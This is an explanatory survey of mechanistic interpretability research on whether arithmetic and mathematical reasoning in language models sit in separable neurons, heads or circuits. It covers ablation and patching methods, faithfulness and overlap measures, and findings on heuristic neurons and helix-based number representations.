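# Whether mathematical skill is localized in separable components of language models

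## The question and the parts of a language model it concerns

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous, varied body of writing to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Once trained, it can translate, hold a conversation, write computer code and do mathematics. Since about 2023, some researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reconstruct the computations inside trained networks, have investigated whether a model's ability to calculate and reason mathematically sits in identifiable parts or relies on parts the model uses for everything it does.

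If a language model does mathematics in separate components, then switching off (ablating) a small fraction of the network could leave a model that still writes good prose but cannot add. Some experiments have had roughly this result. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which ablating a sparse set of "arithmetic neurons" severely impaired arithmetic and left many other abilities comparatively unaffected.

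A model might instead do mathematics with the parts it uses for everything else. Solving a word problem requires reading it, and Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) warn in *Math Neurosurgery* that mathematical reasoning may be entangled with reading comprehension and general knowledge. When they used an existing method to score the weights of small models by their importance for mathematics, the top weights overlapped heavily with those that matter for other tasks.

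Or "mathematics" may be several abilities, each with its own answer. Producing the result of 36 + 59 is calculation. Seeing that a problem calls for an addition, and that a multiplication should follow it, is mathematical reasoning: choosing and ordering the steps, as distinct from carrying each one out. A network could keep calculation in a few specialized neurons and draw on general machinery for the reasoning, in which case the two camps would be right about different things. The issue was still open in 2026, as the title of *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) suggests. (A circuit is a set of components and connections that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task when the rest of the network is neutralized.)

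### From a prompt to a token

The models in question are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. Given the prompt "36 + 59 =", a transformer first splits the text into tokens, the units it processes, which might be 36, +, 59 and =. Some models use a single token for a two-digit number and others use one token per digit. This choice affects studies of arithmetic, and *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested its account of addition across several such schemes.

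An embedding table then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may have a few hundred entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The prompt has four positions, so the model keeps four of these vectors.

The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two stages, a set of attention heads followed by a feed-forward network, or MLP (for multilayer perceptron). In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the stream at one position after layer ℓ is

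$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{MLP}}$$

where the two Δ terms are what the heads and the MLP write. Layers only ever add. The stream at any depth therefore equals the original embedding plus everything that earlier components wrote, and a later component can remove something only by writing its negative. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the Anthropic paper that introduced much of this way of describing transformers, saw hints that some heads and neurons do just that, as a kind of memory management.

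An attention head moves information between positions. At position *i* it compares the stream there with the stream at every position up to and including *i*, and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. It then writes a weighted mixture of what it finds:

$$\text{head output at } i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

Here $x_j$ is the stream at position *j*, $a_{ij}$ is the weight the head gives to that position, and $W_{OV}$ is a matrix, fixed after training, that determines which part of the content the head reads and in what form it writes it. In the example, a head at "=" can put most of its weight on "59" and copy information about that number to its own position. A head at "36" cannot, because "59" comes later and heads cannot attend to later positions.

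The MLP moves nothing between positions. It consists of many neurons, each of which responds to a pattern in the stream at one position. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output as

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{u} n_u\, w_{\text{out},u}, \qquad n_u = g(x \cdot w_{\text{in},u})$$

Neuron *u* compares the stream with its input weights $w_{\text{in},u}$, applies a simple nonlinear function *g* to the result to get its activation $n_u$, and adds its output vector $w_{\text{out},u}$, scaled by that activation, to the stream. For example, a neuron that activates strongly when the stream encodes an even number would push the stream in the same direction each time.

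The model produces its answer from the stream at "=", the last position. The two operands start at earlier positions, and only heads can move information between positions, so no model can get the sum right with neurons alone. Components at the position of "36" cannot help add the 59, because it comes later in the prompt. Researchers disagree about how the model combines the two numbers once heads have brought them together.

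After the last layer the model normalizes the final vector and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix. This gives a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores $s$ into probabilities:

$$p(\text{95}) = \frac{e^{s_{95}}}{\sum_{v} e^{s_v}}$$

where *v* runs over the whole vocabulary. If "95" comes out far ahead, the model prints 95. To write anything longer it appends the new token to the prompt and runs the whole procedure again with the same weights.

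Because the stream is a sum, the score of "95" is also a sum, apart from the normalization. Ferrando and colleagues split it into one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the original embedding. These terms alone don't answer the localization question, because they leave out the indirect effect a component has when later components use what it writes. Researchers therefore rely mainly on experiments that alter a component and measure what happens to the answer.

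A component here is any part of the model that an experimenter can single out and alter: a weight, a neuron, a head, a whole layer, or a direction in the activations. Components differ greatly in size. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) gives the dimensions of the six models studied, including Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B. That model has 80 layers, each with 64 heads and 28,672 neurons. In total, it has 5,120 heads, about 2.3 million neurons and some 70 billion weights. A claim that mathematics occupies "one per cent of the model" means little without a unit, since one per cent of the weights, spread evenly, could include weights from every neuron.

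Elhage and colleagues point out that the stream has no privileged set of axes. If one rotated it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model would behave exactly as before. No single entry of the vector has special standing, so a researcher looking for where a model stores, for example, the size of a number looks for a direction, which may involve all the entries. Neurons differ because the function *g* acts on each one separately, which gives some reason to expect a single neuron to mean something by itself.

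The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one. Even if some neurons serve only mathematics, their output passes through the same stream as everything else. Components can still share the stream without interfering with each other. An attention head reads from and writes to a comparatively small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily use subspaces that do not overlap.

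Elhage and colleagues developed this framework on toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and they called their lack of progress on MLPs a major weakness. Much of the later research on arithmetic concerns MLP neurons, which is one reason its results are less tidy than the framework.

### Four kinds of mathematical task

In one-token arithmetic, such as "36 + 59 =", the model must give the answer immediately, without writing out any working. Han and colleagues pose all 46 of their tasks, which range from grammar to social judgement, as predictions of the next token. Nine of the tasks are arithmetic, including problems in digits ("132 - 129 ="), similar problems in words, and linear equations. Each item comes in two versions that differ in one detail, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and the researchers keep only items for which the model gets both versions right. This pairing makes the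 format useful for localization because hardly anything differs between the two runs except the sum. The format is also a rather artificial way to do mathematics, and it tests calculation with almost no reasoning around it.

Grade-school word problems require reasoning as well as arithmetic. The standard collection is GSM8K, released in 2021. In a problem of this type, a shop might sell 36 apples in the morning and 59 in the afternoon at 2 dollars each, and the model has to calculate the shop's revenue. A model normally writes out a chain of thought, the intermediate steps before its answer, which here would be 36 + 59 = 95 and 95 × 2 = 190. This may take dozens of tokens, each requiring a full pass through the network. Christ and colleagues follow the usual procedure of putting eight worked examples before each question, and they score each model on the same 200 randomly chosen problems.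 Because the score depends on the final number, an ablation that damages reading, planning or arithmetic will show up as a wrong number in each case. This makes a drop in GSM8K accuracy much harder to interpret than a wrong answer to 36 + 59.

Competition problems rely even more on reasoning. The usual benchmark is MATH, also from 2021. An easy problem in this style might give the sum of two numbers, 95, and their product, 2,124, and ask for the sum of their squares. The numbers are 36 and 59 again, but a solver can get the answer without finding them by using the identity a² + b² = (a + b)² − 2ab, which gives 9,025 − 4,248 = 4,777. The arithmetic is still elementary, but a model that does it perfectly can fail if it misses the identity.

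In formal proof, the author writes a statement and its proof as code in a proof assistant such as Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a program checks that every inference is valid. For example, one could ask a model to prove in Lean that the identity above holds for all integers a and b. Lean rejects the proof if any step is invalid, whereas a GSM8K answer is checked only against a final number and can be correct even if the reasoning is faulty.

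Nearly all localization work uses one-token arithmetic and grade-school word problems, and hardly any of it tests formal proof. Christ and colleagues also ran their experiments on MATH, where they report the same pattern as on GSM8K. Switching off a neuron requires access to a model's weights, so most studies use open models, whose weights are public. Christ and colleagues use models with 1 to 8 billion weights, and Han and colleagues use models with 24 to 123 billion. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) are an exception because they work at Anthropic and could study the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. It is not yet known whether results from word problems in small open models carry over to systems that write long formal proofs.

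### Why a model that only proves theorems would be useful

Some of the interest in localization is practical. Christ and colleagues would like to improve a model's mathematics without disturbing the rest of its behaviour. A more ambitious motive comes from proposals for AI with verified guarantees. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* for building powerful AI so that it provably satisfies requirements that humans specify, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), citing Dalrymple and colleagues, lists "guaranteed safety by design" as a research area. These schemes combine a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies that the AI meets the specification. Tegmark describes a version for software in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. A person writes the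 specification, an AI writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a small checker verifies the proof. Nobody has to trust the AI, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it and the checker can be short enough for people to inspect. For Metamath, a very simple formal system, 350 lines of Python check some 40,000 theorems in a few seconds. The weak point is the specification. *provably safe ai*, a sceptical post on the forum LessWrong, asks how anyone would formalize a requirement such as "this drone flies safely", and where to find an AI safe enough to do the formalizing.

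A proof checker rejects invalid proofs, but a general model that writes valid ones can still write code, give advice and deceive people. A prover that could only do mathematics would be less worrying, so it matters whether engineers can extract mathematical skill by making a smaller or restricted model that keeps this skill and loses the rest. The Singapore Consensus describes a related idea, distilling part of what a model has learned into formally verified code, and counts it as a form of capability reduction when the model can code up only some of what it knows. That method replaces the network with code, while extraction would keep part of the network running. Extraction might work if mathematical skill has enough machinery of its own for engineers to keep that machinery and discard most of the rest. But proving theorems may draw on so much of what a model uses to read, plan and write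 code that any model able to prove them would still be a general one.

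## What it takes to show that a skill is localized

The claim that a model's arithmetic is localized in a few hundred neurons can mean several things. Information about the answer is decodable from the neurons if a simple classifier trained on their activity can read it off. The set of neurons is necessary if the model cannot add without it, and sufficient if the model can add with it alone. It is selective if ablating it harms arithmetic and spares other skills, and compact if it makes up a small part of the model. The other claims mean little without compactness, because the whole network is necessary and sufficient for everything it does.

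Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the rest. Decodability is the easiest to show and implies the least. A classifier could probably detect from the activations at the "=" in "36 + 59 =" that 59 is odd, but later components may not use that fact. In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) trained classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether a short argument was valid. By layer 21 of 36 in the open model Qwen3-8B, the classifiers were almost always right, but the researchers still needed ablations to argue that the model relies on this information.

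### Measuring what survives an ablation

An ablation rarely leaves a model with all of a skill or none of it, so researchers need a scale. Raw accuracy is a poor one, because guessing earns a different score on each task. Kean and Boix-Adsera correct for guessing:

$$R = \frac{\text{retained accuracy} - \text{chance}}{\text{intact accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

*R* is 1 if the model has lost nothing and 0 if it does no better than guessing. The table below applies the formula to an invented model, in which set A contains 0.1% of the neurons.

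| Task | Chance | Intact | A ablated | *R* | Random set ablated | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0% | 90% | 9% | 0.10 | 87% | 0.97 |
| Grammar, two options | 50% | 90% | 56% | 0.15 | 90% | 1.00 |
| Capital cities, four options | 25% | 85% | 37% | 0.20 | 82% | 0.95 |

Ablating A makes addition collapse, while ablating a random set of the same size does almost no damage, so A is necessary for addition. But the other two skills collapse as well (56% accuracy on grammar is close to the 50% expected from guessing), so A is not selective. It probably belongs to machinery that the skills share. A researcher who had tested only addition could easily have called these "arithmetic neurons".

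Set B is also invented and the same size, but it behaves differently. The last two columns show the results of keeping B and ablating everything else.

| Task | Chance | Intact | B ablated | *R* | Only B kept | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0% | 90% | 9% | 0.10 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Grammar, two options | 50% | 90% | 88% | 0.95 | 52% | 0.05 |
| Capital cities, four options | 25% | 85% | 82% | 0.95 | 25% | 0.00 |

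B is selective for addition but not sufficient for it. Its neurons might combine the two operands, for example, but still need attention heads to supply those operands. Extracting addition would require B and everything B depends on, which could include set A.

Selectivity also depends on which tasks a researcher tests. Disabling set B spares grammar and geography, but the model might still need set B to compare dates or tell the time. *R* is also more sensitive to small changes in accuracy when the intact model scores close to chance. On a two-option test of multi-step deduction, Kean and Boix-Adsera's intact Qwen model scored 73.6% and their Gemma model 98.9%. A loss of five percentage points would lower *R* by 0.21 for Qwen and by 0.10 for Gemma.

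### Ways to switch a component off

The simplest method, zero ablation, replaces a component's activations with zeros. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) explain in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that this can mislead because activations are seldom zero in normal operation, so zeroing them can put the rest of the network into a state that did not occur in training. A drop in accuracy may then come from that unusual state rather than from the loss of the component.

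Mean ablation replaces the component's activity with its average over many texts. This disrupts the model less, but the average can also be a state that never occurs. For example, the average of the vectors for 12, 36 and 59 may not represent any number.

Counterfactual ablation uses activation patching, in which the researcher copies activity from one run of the model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates patching with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on both, then reruns the Colosseum prompt with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information that distinguishes the prompts. To ablate a component during "36 + 59 =", a researcher can give it the activity it had during "36 + 12 =", so that its value is always one it produces on some input.

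Most research on circuits uses this method and measures faithfulness, the counterpart of *R* for a circuit. The researcher runs the model on the original ("clean") prompt but gives every part outside the circuit its activity from the altered ("corrupted") prompt:

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_{\varnothing}}{m - m_{\varnothing}}$$

Here *m* is the intact model's performance on the clean prompt, $m_{\varnothing}$ its performance when everything comes from the corrupted run, and $m_C$ its performance when only the circuit stays clean. Performance is usually measured as the difference between two token scores, here the score of "95" minus the score of "48", the answer to 36 + 12. If this difference is 6 for the intact model, −6 for the fully corrupted model, and 4.2 for the circuit, then *F* = (4.2 + 6) / (6 + 6) = 0.85. Hanna and colleagues look for the smallest circuit that reaches 0.85. *F* can exceed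 1 when the circuit leaves out parts that work against the correct answer.

A faithful circuit is sufficient only in a limited sense, because the rest of the network still runs on "36 + 12 =" during the test and can supply the information that the task is addition and the first number is 36. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) note in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that circuits found this way typically fail once everything outside them is set to zero. This stricter test is the relevant one for extraction. A smaller model could store fixed averages as constants with almost no extra memory or computation, but it would have no larger network running alongside it on a similar sum.

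### The random baseline

Removing any part of a network reduces its capacity, so a drop in accuracy is informative only in comparison with the drop from removing something else. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, build this comparison into their measure of necessity:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy with a random set ablated} - \text{accuracy with the chosen set ablated}}{\text{intact accuracy}}$$

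For set A and addition this gives (87 − 9) / 90 = 0.87. They draw the random set from components outside the chosen set, with the same number of heads and MLPs. This control may still be too lenient. Hanna and colleagues point out that some neurons have activity up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and that even small errors in their values can be disastrous for a model. A search that favours large differences in activity will tend to pick these neurons, and a random sample will usually miss them. A better control would also match the size of the activity.

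To measure selectivity, Li and Subramani compared the damage to a task from ablating its own circuit with the average damage from ablating the circuits of other tasks. They studied six tasks, one of them addition, in five open models with 2 to 4 billion weights. When the circuits consisted of whole heads and MLPs, the difference was 0.7 percentage points, so ablating another task's circuit hurt a task about as much on average as ablating its own. When the circuits consisted of individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points.

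The same models therefore look modular or not depending on the unit of analysis. Whole MLPs are probably too coarse. In one of the models, the six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLPs. Individual neurons pose a different problem because the ones that mattered varied between examples. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons important for one example were important for at least half of the examples.

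Addition was a partial exception at the level of heads and MLPs. Li and Subramani compared circuits in pairs and ablated only the components that belonged to one of the two. Ablating the components specific to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. None of the ablations for the other five tasks was nearly as selective.

### Whether different methods find the same parts

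To compare two sets of components, researchers usually divide the number of members they share by the number that appear in either one:

$$\text{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

This intersection over union is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Its value by chance depends on the size of the sets. Two random sets that each contain a fraction *p* of the model share about *p*² of it and together cover 2*p* − *p*², so their expected overlap is *p* / (2 − *p*). This is about 0.05% when each set contains 0.1% of the model and 5.3% when each contains 10%, so an overlap of 5% is a hundred times the chance level for the small sets but no better than chance for the large ones. The formula holds only if every component is equally likely to appear. Methods that favour MLPs will produce overlapping circuits for almost any pair of tasks, because a model has few MLPs.

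The main attempt to compare methods by the same measure is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). It measures how faithful a method's circuits are at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. One of its scores is the area between the curve of faithfulness against circuit size and perfect faithfulness, so a method does well only if its small circuits are also faithful.

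The benchmark includes addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits. For Llama 3.1 8B, random circuits scored 0.75 and the best methods scored 0.00 after rounding. A score that low is possible only if a circuit with about a twentieth of the connections already recovers most of the model's preference for the right answer. So small circuits for arithmetic exist in this model, at least under counterfactual ablation. Mueller and colleagues ran this test on no other model, because Gemma and Qwen split numbers into digits and GPT-2 Small could hardly do the arithmetic.

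Two methods can score well on the same task and still select different parts of a model. Li and Subramani ran two leading methods on the same models and tasks, and the two circuits for a task had an average overlap of only 0.23. The circuits that one method found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

The circuit found also depends on the exact form of the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of one task and reports average overlaps between 0.30 and 0.66, against about 0.03 expected by chance. In one case, a variant's own circuit recovered 93% of the behaviour, while another variant's circuit recovered 39%. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies eight defensible research choices, including the type of ablation, the size threshold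 and the random seed. The resulting circuits were more stable than random ones of equal size, with an instability score of 0.27 against 0.42, but they still varied substantially.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-2 on a standard task in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". They searched for a set of connections that could do the task with all the others set to zero, then for another set that avoided the first. Each set contained under 4% of the model's connections and got every answer right. The sets shared 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%, compared with about 46 expected by chance. Removing either set while leaving the rest of the model in place lowered accuracy to about 46%, roughly the level of guessing. Both sets therefore pass the tests of necessity and sufficiency, even though they are almost entirely different.

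Chen and colleagues conclude that a model has many routes to the same answer and that no circuit should count as *the* mechanism for a task. A sceptic could reply that their search had some 32,500 connections to choose from and was explicitly rewarded for finding an alternative, so it may have assembled a route that the intact model does not use. Their experiment does not settle this. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) also documents unstable circuits, but cautions that such comparisons count every connection equally and that a stable core might remain if researchers weighted connections by importance. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the most effective improvements in a competition on the benchmark included combining several methods and discarding components whose contribution was unstable.

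A list of neurons from a single method is weak evidence about where a model's arithmetic skill is located. A claim about the skill itself, such as that ablating a small set of neurons destroys addition but leaves grammar intact, can be true even if another method would have chosen different neurons.

### Four ways to misread the result

An ablation can destroy a model's ability to express an answer while leaving its ability to find the answer intact. Kean and Boix-Adsera asked their models to reply "1" if an argument was valid and "2" if it was not. In Qwen's final layers, they found a two-dimensional subspace that seemed to serve this reply format instead of logic. Ablating it reduced the model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions to 0% when the answers were labeled 1 and 2, but did not affect its accuracy on the same questions when the answers were labeled A and B. A model that had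 lost only the knowledge would still guess right about half the time, so the 0% accuracy suggests that the ablation disrupted how the model gave its answers.

Arithmetic is especially vulnerable to this problem because its answers are numbers, so an ablation that suppresses number tokens would ruin every sum even if the model could still calculate. Researchers can check for this by keeping the question the same and changing the answer format from digits to words or multiple choice, and by asking the model to copy a number without calculating. These checks can't always distinguish damage to calculation from damage to output. When Kean and Boix-Adsera ablated Gemma's last subspace, the model lost some accuracy in every format, possibly because all the formats share a more abstract output stage.

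Models can also compensate for damage. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a model with 7 billion weights as it completed factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance by converting its output directly into token scores, and also by ablating it, using its activity on 15 other prompts, to see how far the top answer's score fell. Ablation should lower the score by at least as much as the layer's direct contribution, because it removes that contribution and can also disrupt later layers that depend on it. For most layers, the score fell by less. When they ablated the attention heads in layer 18, for instance, those in layer 20 contributed more than in the intact model and made up part of the loss. Some later MLPs that normally lower the top answer's score also lowered it less.

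This interplay also occurs without an ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to undo part of what the layer before it has just written. The strength of the correction depends on how strongly the earlier layer wrote, and numbers are among the tokens where it happens most.

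Self-repair, in which other components compensate for an ablated one, makes important components look dispensable. It could also make a shared component look specific to one skill. If a component serves both grammar and addition, but the model has a backup only for grammar, ablating the component will hurt only addition. The best protection is to ablate many components together, including the backups. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends something similar. It distinguishes exploratory experiments, which typically patch one component at a time, from confirmatory ones, which patch many at once to test whether a proposed circuit is complete.

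Researchers often support a claim about location by editing the weights there and showing that the behaviour changes. A successful edit on its own doesn't show that the edit had to happen there, or that edits work better where the evidence for localization is stronger. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) shows that the place where a method locates a fact need not be the best place to edit it. So if strengthening a set of weights improves a model's arithmetic, those weights can influence arithmetic but may not store it. Researchers can test this by making edits of the same size elsewhere in the model. If those work equally well, the original edit is weak evidence about location. A failed edit also does not refute a location that ablation and retention tests support.

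The last problem comes from the paired prompts themselves, and it matters most for the question of shared machinery. The methods that did best in the benchmark are mostly fast approximations to patching. For each component they multiply two quantities, the change in its activity between the two prompts and the sensitivity of the answer to that activity:

$$\text{score} \approx (z' - z) \cdot \nabla m$$

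Here *z* and *z′* are the component's activity on the clean and the corrupted prompt. If they are equal, the score is zero, however much the model needs the component. With "36 + 59 =" and "36 + 12 =", the second number comes after "36" and "+", so everything the model computes at those two positions is identical in both runs and scores zero. So does any component at "=" whose activity reflects only that the task is an addition. Exact patching misses these components too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains that patching a direction in the activations has an effect only if the two prompts activate that direction differently.

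This is why Mueller and colleagues say that the counterfactual prompt largely defines the task. A pair that differs in the second number finds the parts that handle the second number, and a pair such as "59 + 36 =" and "59 − 36 =" finds the parts that distinguish the operations. Neither will find what the model uses to read any prompt at all. Suppose a researcher finds a circuit for addition with pairs of sums and a circuit for grammar with pairs of sentences. Each search is liable to discard the machinery that the two skills share, so the circuits will tend to look more separate than the skills are. (The bias has limits: Hanna and colleagues found every MLP in every one of their circuits.)

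Using several kinds of counterfactual, including unrelated text, reduces the problem. A more direct remedy is to hold everything outside the proposed set at zero or at a neutral average and see whether the skill survives. It will fail if it depends on shared components that the search missed. Kean and Boix-Adsera test their subspaces this way, using averages from neutral text. But they test one layer at a time and let the others run normally, so a subspace can be sufficient at that layer while the rest of the network still processes the prompt and produces the answer.

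## How models add and multiply

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, used activation patching to find which layers move the operands of a sum to the last position and which turn them into a result. They worked mainly with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. They ran the model on two questions that differed only in the operands, copied the output of one attention layer or one MLP at one position from one run into the other, and measured how far the answer shifted.

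The largest shifts came from the first layer's MLP at the operand positions, from attention in layers 11 to 18 at the last position, and from the MLPs around layer 20 at the last position. To distinguish components that carry the operands from components that carry the result, a second experiment used pairs with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Copying a component that holds only the result should then change nothing. The last-position MLPs in the second half of the network accounted for 40.2% of the effect of all MLPs in the first experiment but only 4.4% in the second, while the attention layers mattered about as much in both. Attention therefore seems to carry the operands to the last position, where late MLPs produce the result. Three other models with 2.8 to 7 billion weights showed the same pattern.

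### Neurons that each apply a simple rule

A single MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, so the next step was to find which of them matter. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) did this mainly in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. Their prompts had four tokens, such as "226 - 68 =", with operands up to 300 and answers that fit in one token, which in this model means numbers below about 1,000. They kept only prompts that the model completes correctly.

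The researchers began with whole heads and MLPs, patching in activity from a random prompt with a different answer, such as "21 + 17 =". Most MLPs mattered, but very few heads did. Their addition circuit consists of every MLP and six of the model's 1,024 heads, with a faithfulness of 0.97. Three heads appear in the circuits for all four operations. Head 2 in layer 2 copies the operator to the last position, head 13 in layer 15 copies the second operand, and head 21 in layer 16 copies the first. Performance did not change when the researchers blocked earlier heads from moving information into the positions these three read from, so each seems to deliver information about only one token.

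Next they trained linear classifiers to read the answer from the residual stream at each layer and position. The classifiers succeeded only at the last position, and only from layer 16 onwards. The MLPs in layers 16 to 31 were therefore the likely place where the model writes the answer, and the researchers patched the neurons in these layers one at a time. They scored each neuron by

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r') - P(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r) - P^*(r)}{P^*(r)}\right]$$

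Here *r* is the right answer (158), *r′* is the answer to the other prompt (38), and *P* and *P\** are the probabilities before and after patching. Suppose patching a neuron raises the probability of 38 from 1% to 2% and lowers that of 158 from 80% to 64%. The two terms are then 1 and 0.25, and *E* is 0.625. Because both terms are relative changes, a rise from 0.001% to 0.002% would count as much as one from 1% to 2%.

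After averaging *E* over many prompts, they ranked the neurons in each layer and found that few had a large effect. They then kept the top 200 in each of the 16 late layers, about 1.5% of each layer, and replaced the activity of the others with its average. Faithfulness stayed high, and an appendix reports the same result when only 1% are kept. Each operation has its own list of 3,200 neurons, and the lists for two operations have an average intersection over union of 54%, compared with less than 1% for two random lists of that size. The four operations therefore share many neurons, though many others are specific to one operation.

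The figure of 1% applies only to the second half of the network. Nikankin and colleagues left the MLPs in layers 0 to 15 whole, which hold half of the model's MLP neurons, and kept the circuit's attention heads (six for addition, 22 for the four operations together). In a further test, they kept only 1% of the neurons in layer 0's MLP without much loss, but neither test, as they describe it, removed neurons from layers 1 to 15. The early layers may contain many neurons that arithmetic doesn't need, but this experiment cannot show it.

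Two other choices made the test easier to pass. The averages came from arithmetic prompts of the same four-token form, so the ablated neurons could still signal that a number should come next. Faithfulness here also compares the score of the right answer with the highest score of any token, so a circuit can come close to 1 and still rank a wrong number first on some prompts. The experiment is good evidence that a small set of late neurons holds most of what distinguishes one sum from another, but weaker evidence that these neurons would work in a smaller model.

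To see what each neuron does, the researchers plotted its activity against both operands. Many of the plots showed stripes, bands or grids that a person can describe as a rule, and the researchers sorted these patterns into five kinds.

| Kind of neuron | Active when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | an operand or the result lies in an interval | differences between 150 and 180 |
| Modulo | an operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | differences divisible by 8 |
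| Digit pattern | an operand or the result has certain digits | sums with a 6 in the tens place |
| Identical operands | the two operands are equal | 226 − 226, where it promotes 0 |
| Multiple results | a quotient is one of a few numbers | quotients of 4, 5 or 7 |

Some neurons respond to both operands and directly raise the scores of the results that fit their rules. For "226 - 68 =", the first neuron in the table raises the score of every number from 150 to 180. No single neuron determines the answer, but 158 gets the highest score because it fits more of the active neurons' rules than any other number. Other neurons respond to only one operand and write information that later layers use.

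Nikankin and colleagues counted a neuron as following a rule if the rule covered at least 60% of the prompts that activated the neuron most. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 neurons follow at least one rule. The threshold is a judgement call, and the researchers acknowledge that they chose the categories by eye. The ablations are better evidence. Zeroing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts it covers by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other prompts by less. Zeroing neurons from several rules that apply to the same prompt lowered accuracy far more than zeroing the same number of neurons whose rules do not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, zeroing 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to the prompt brought accuracy close to zero.

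These controls are strict in one respect, because the comparison neurons also belonged to the arithmetic circuit. The experiments therefore show that different neurons contribute to different sums. They do not test whether those neurons are specific to arithmetic, because the researchers measured only arithmetic.

The rules also help explain the model's mistakes. Prompts it answered wrongly had slightly more matching neurons than prompts it answered correctly, but those neurons gave a little less total support to the right answer. Across Pythia's public training checkpoints, the rules accumulate gradually, with no sign that they replaced an earlier, different method.

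### Numbers as positions on circles

A second group of studies starts from the way models represent numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave GPT-J the numbers from 0 to 360 and looked for regularities in the residual stream after the first layer. One component grew steadily with the number, at least up to 99. Others rose and fell with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which means that the vectors for 6, 16 and 26 have something in common. The researchers added a period of 100 and modelled the vector for a number *a* as

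$$h_a = C\,\big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\big], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

where *C* is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. Each period places the number on a circle, like the hand of a clock with *T* hours, and the first entry places it on a line. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, and the four circles share one line.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers ran it on one sum, replaced the vector for the first operand with the fitted helix for a different number, and measured how much the score of the answer for that number rose. The helix raised it by 7.21 at the best layer, compared with 8.34 for the real vector. An approximation using the nine directions in which the vectors vary most raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial of the same size by 3.09. Ablating the helix directions did about as much damage as ablating the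 whole vector.

If numbers are positions on circles, adding them means rotating. The angles of the two operands add up to the angle of the sum, and the position follows from the identity

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

together with the matching one for the sine. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J does this in four steps. It represents each operand as a helix at its own position. A few heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position. MLPs 14 to 18 combine them into the helix of the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert that helix into token scores. Patching 17 of the model's 448 heads together reproduces 80% of the effect of patching all of them. The layers agree well with those that Stolfo and colleagues found in the same model.

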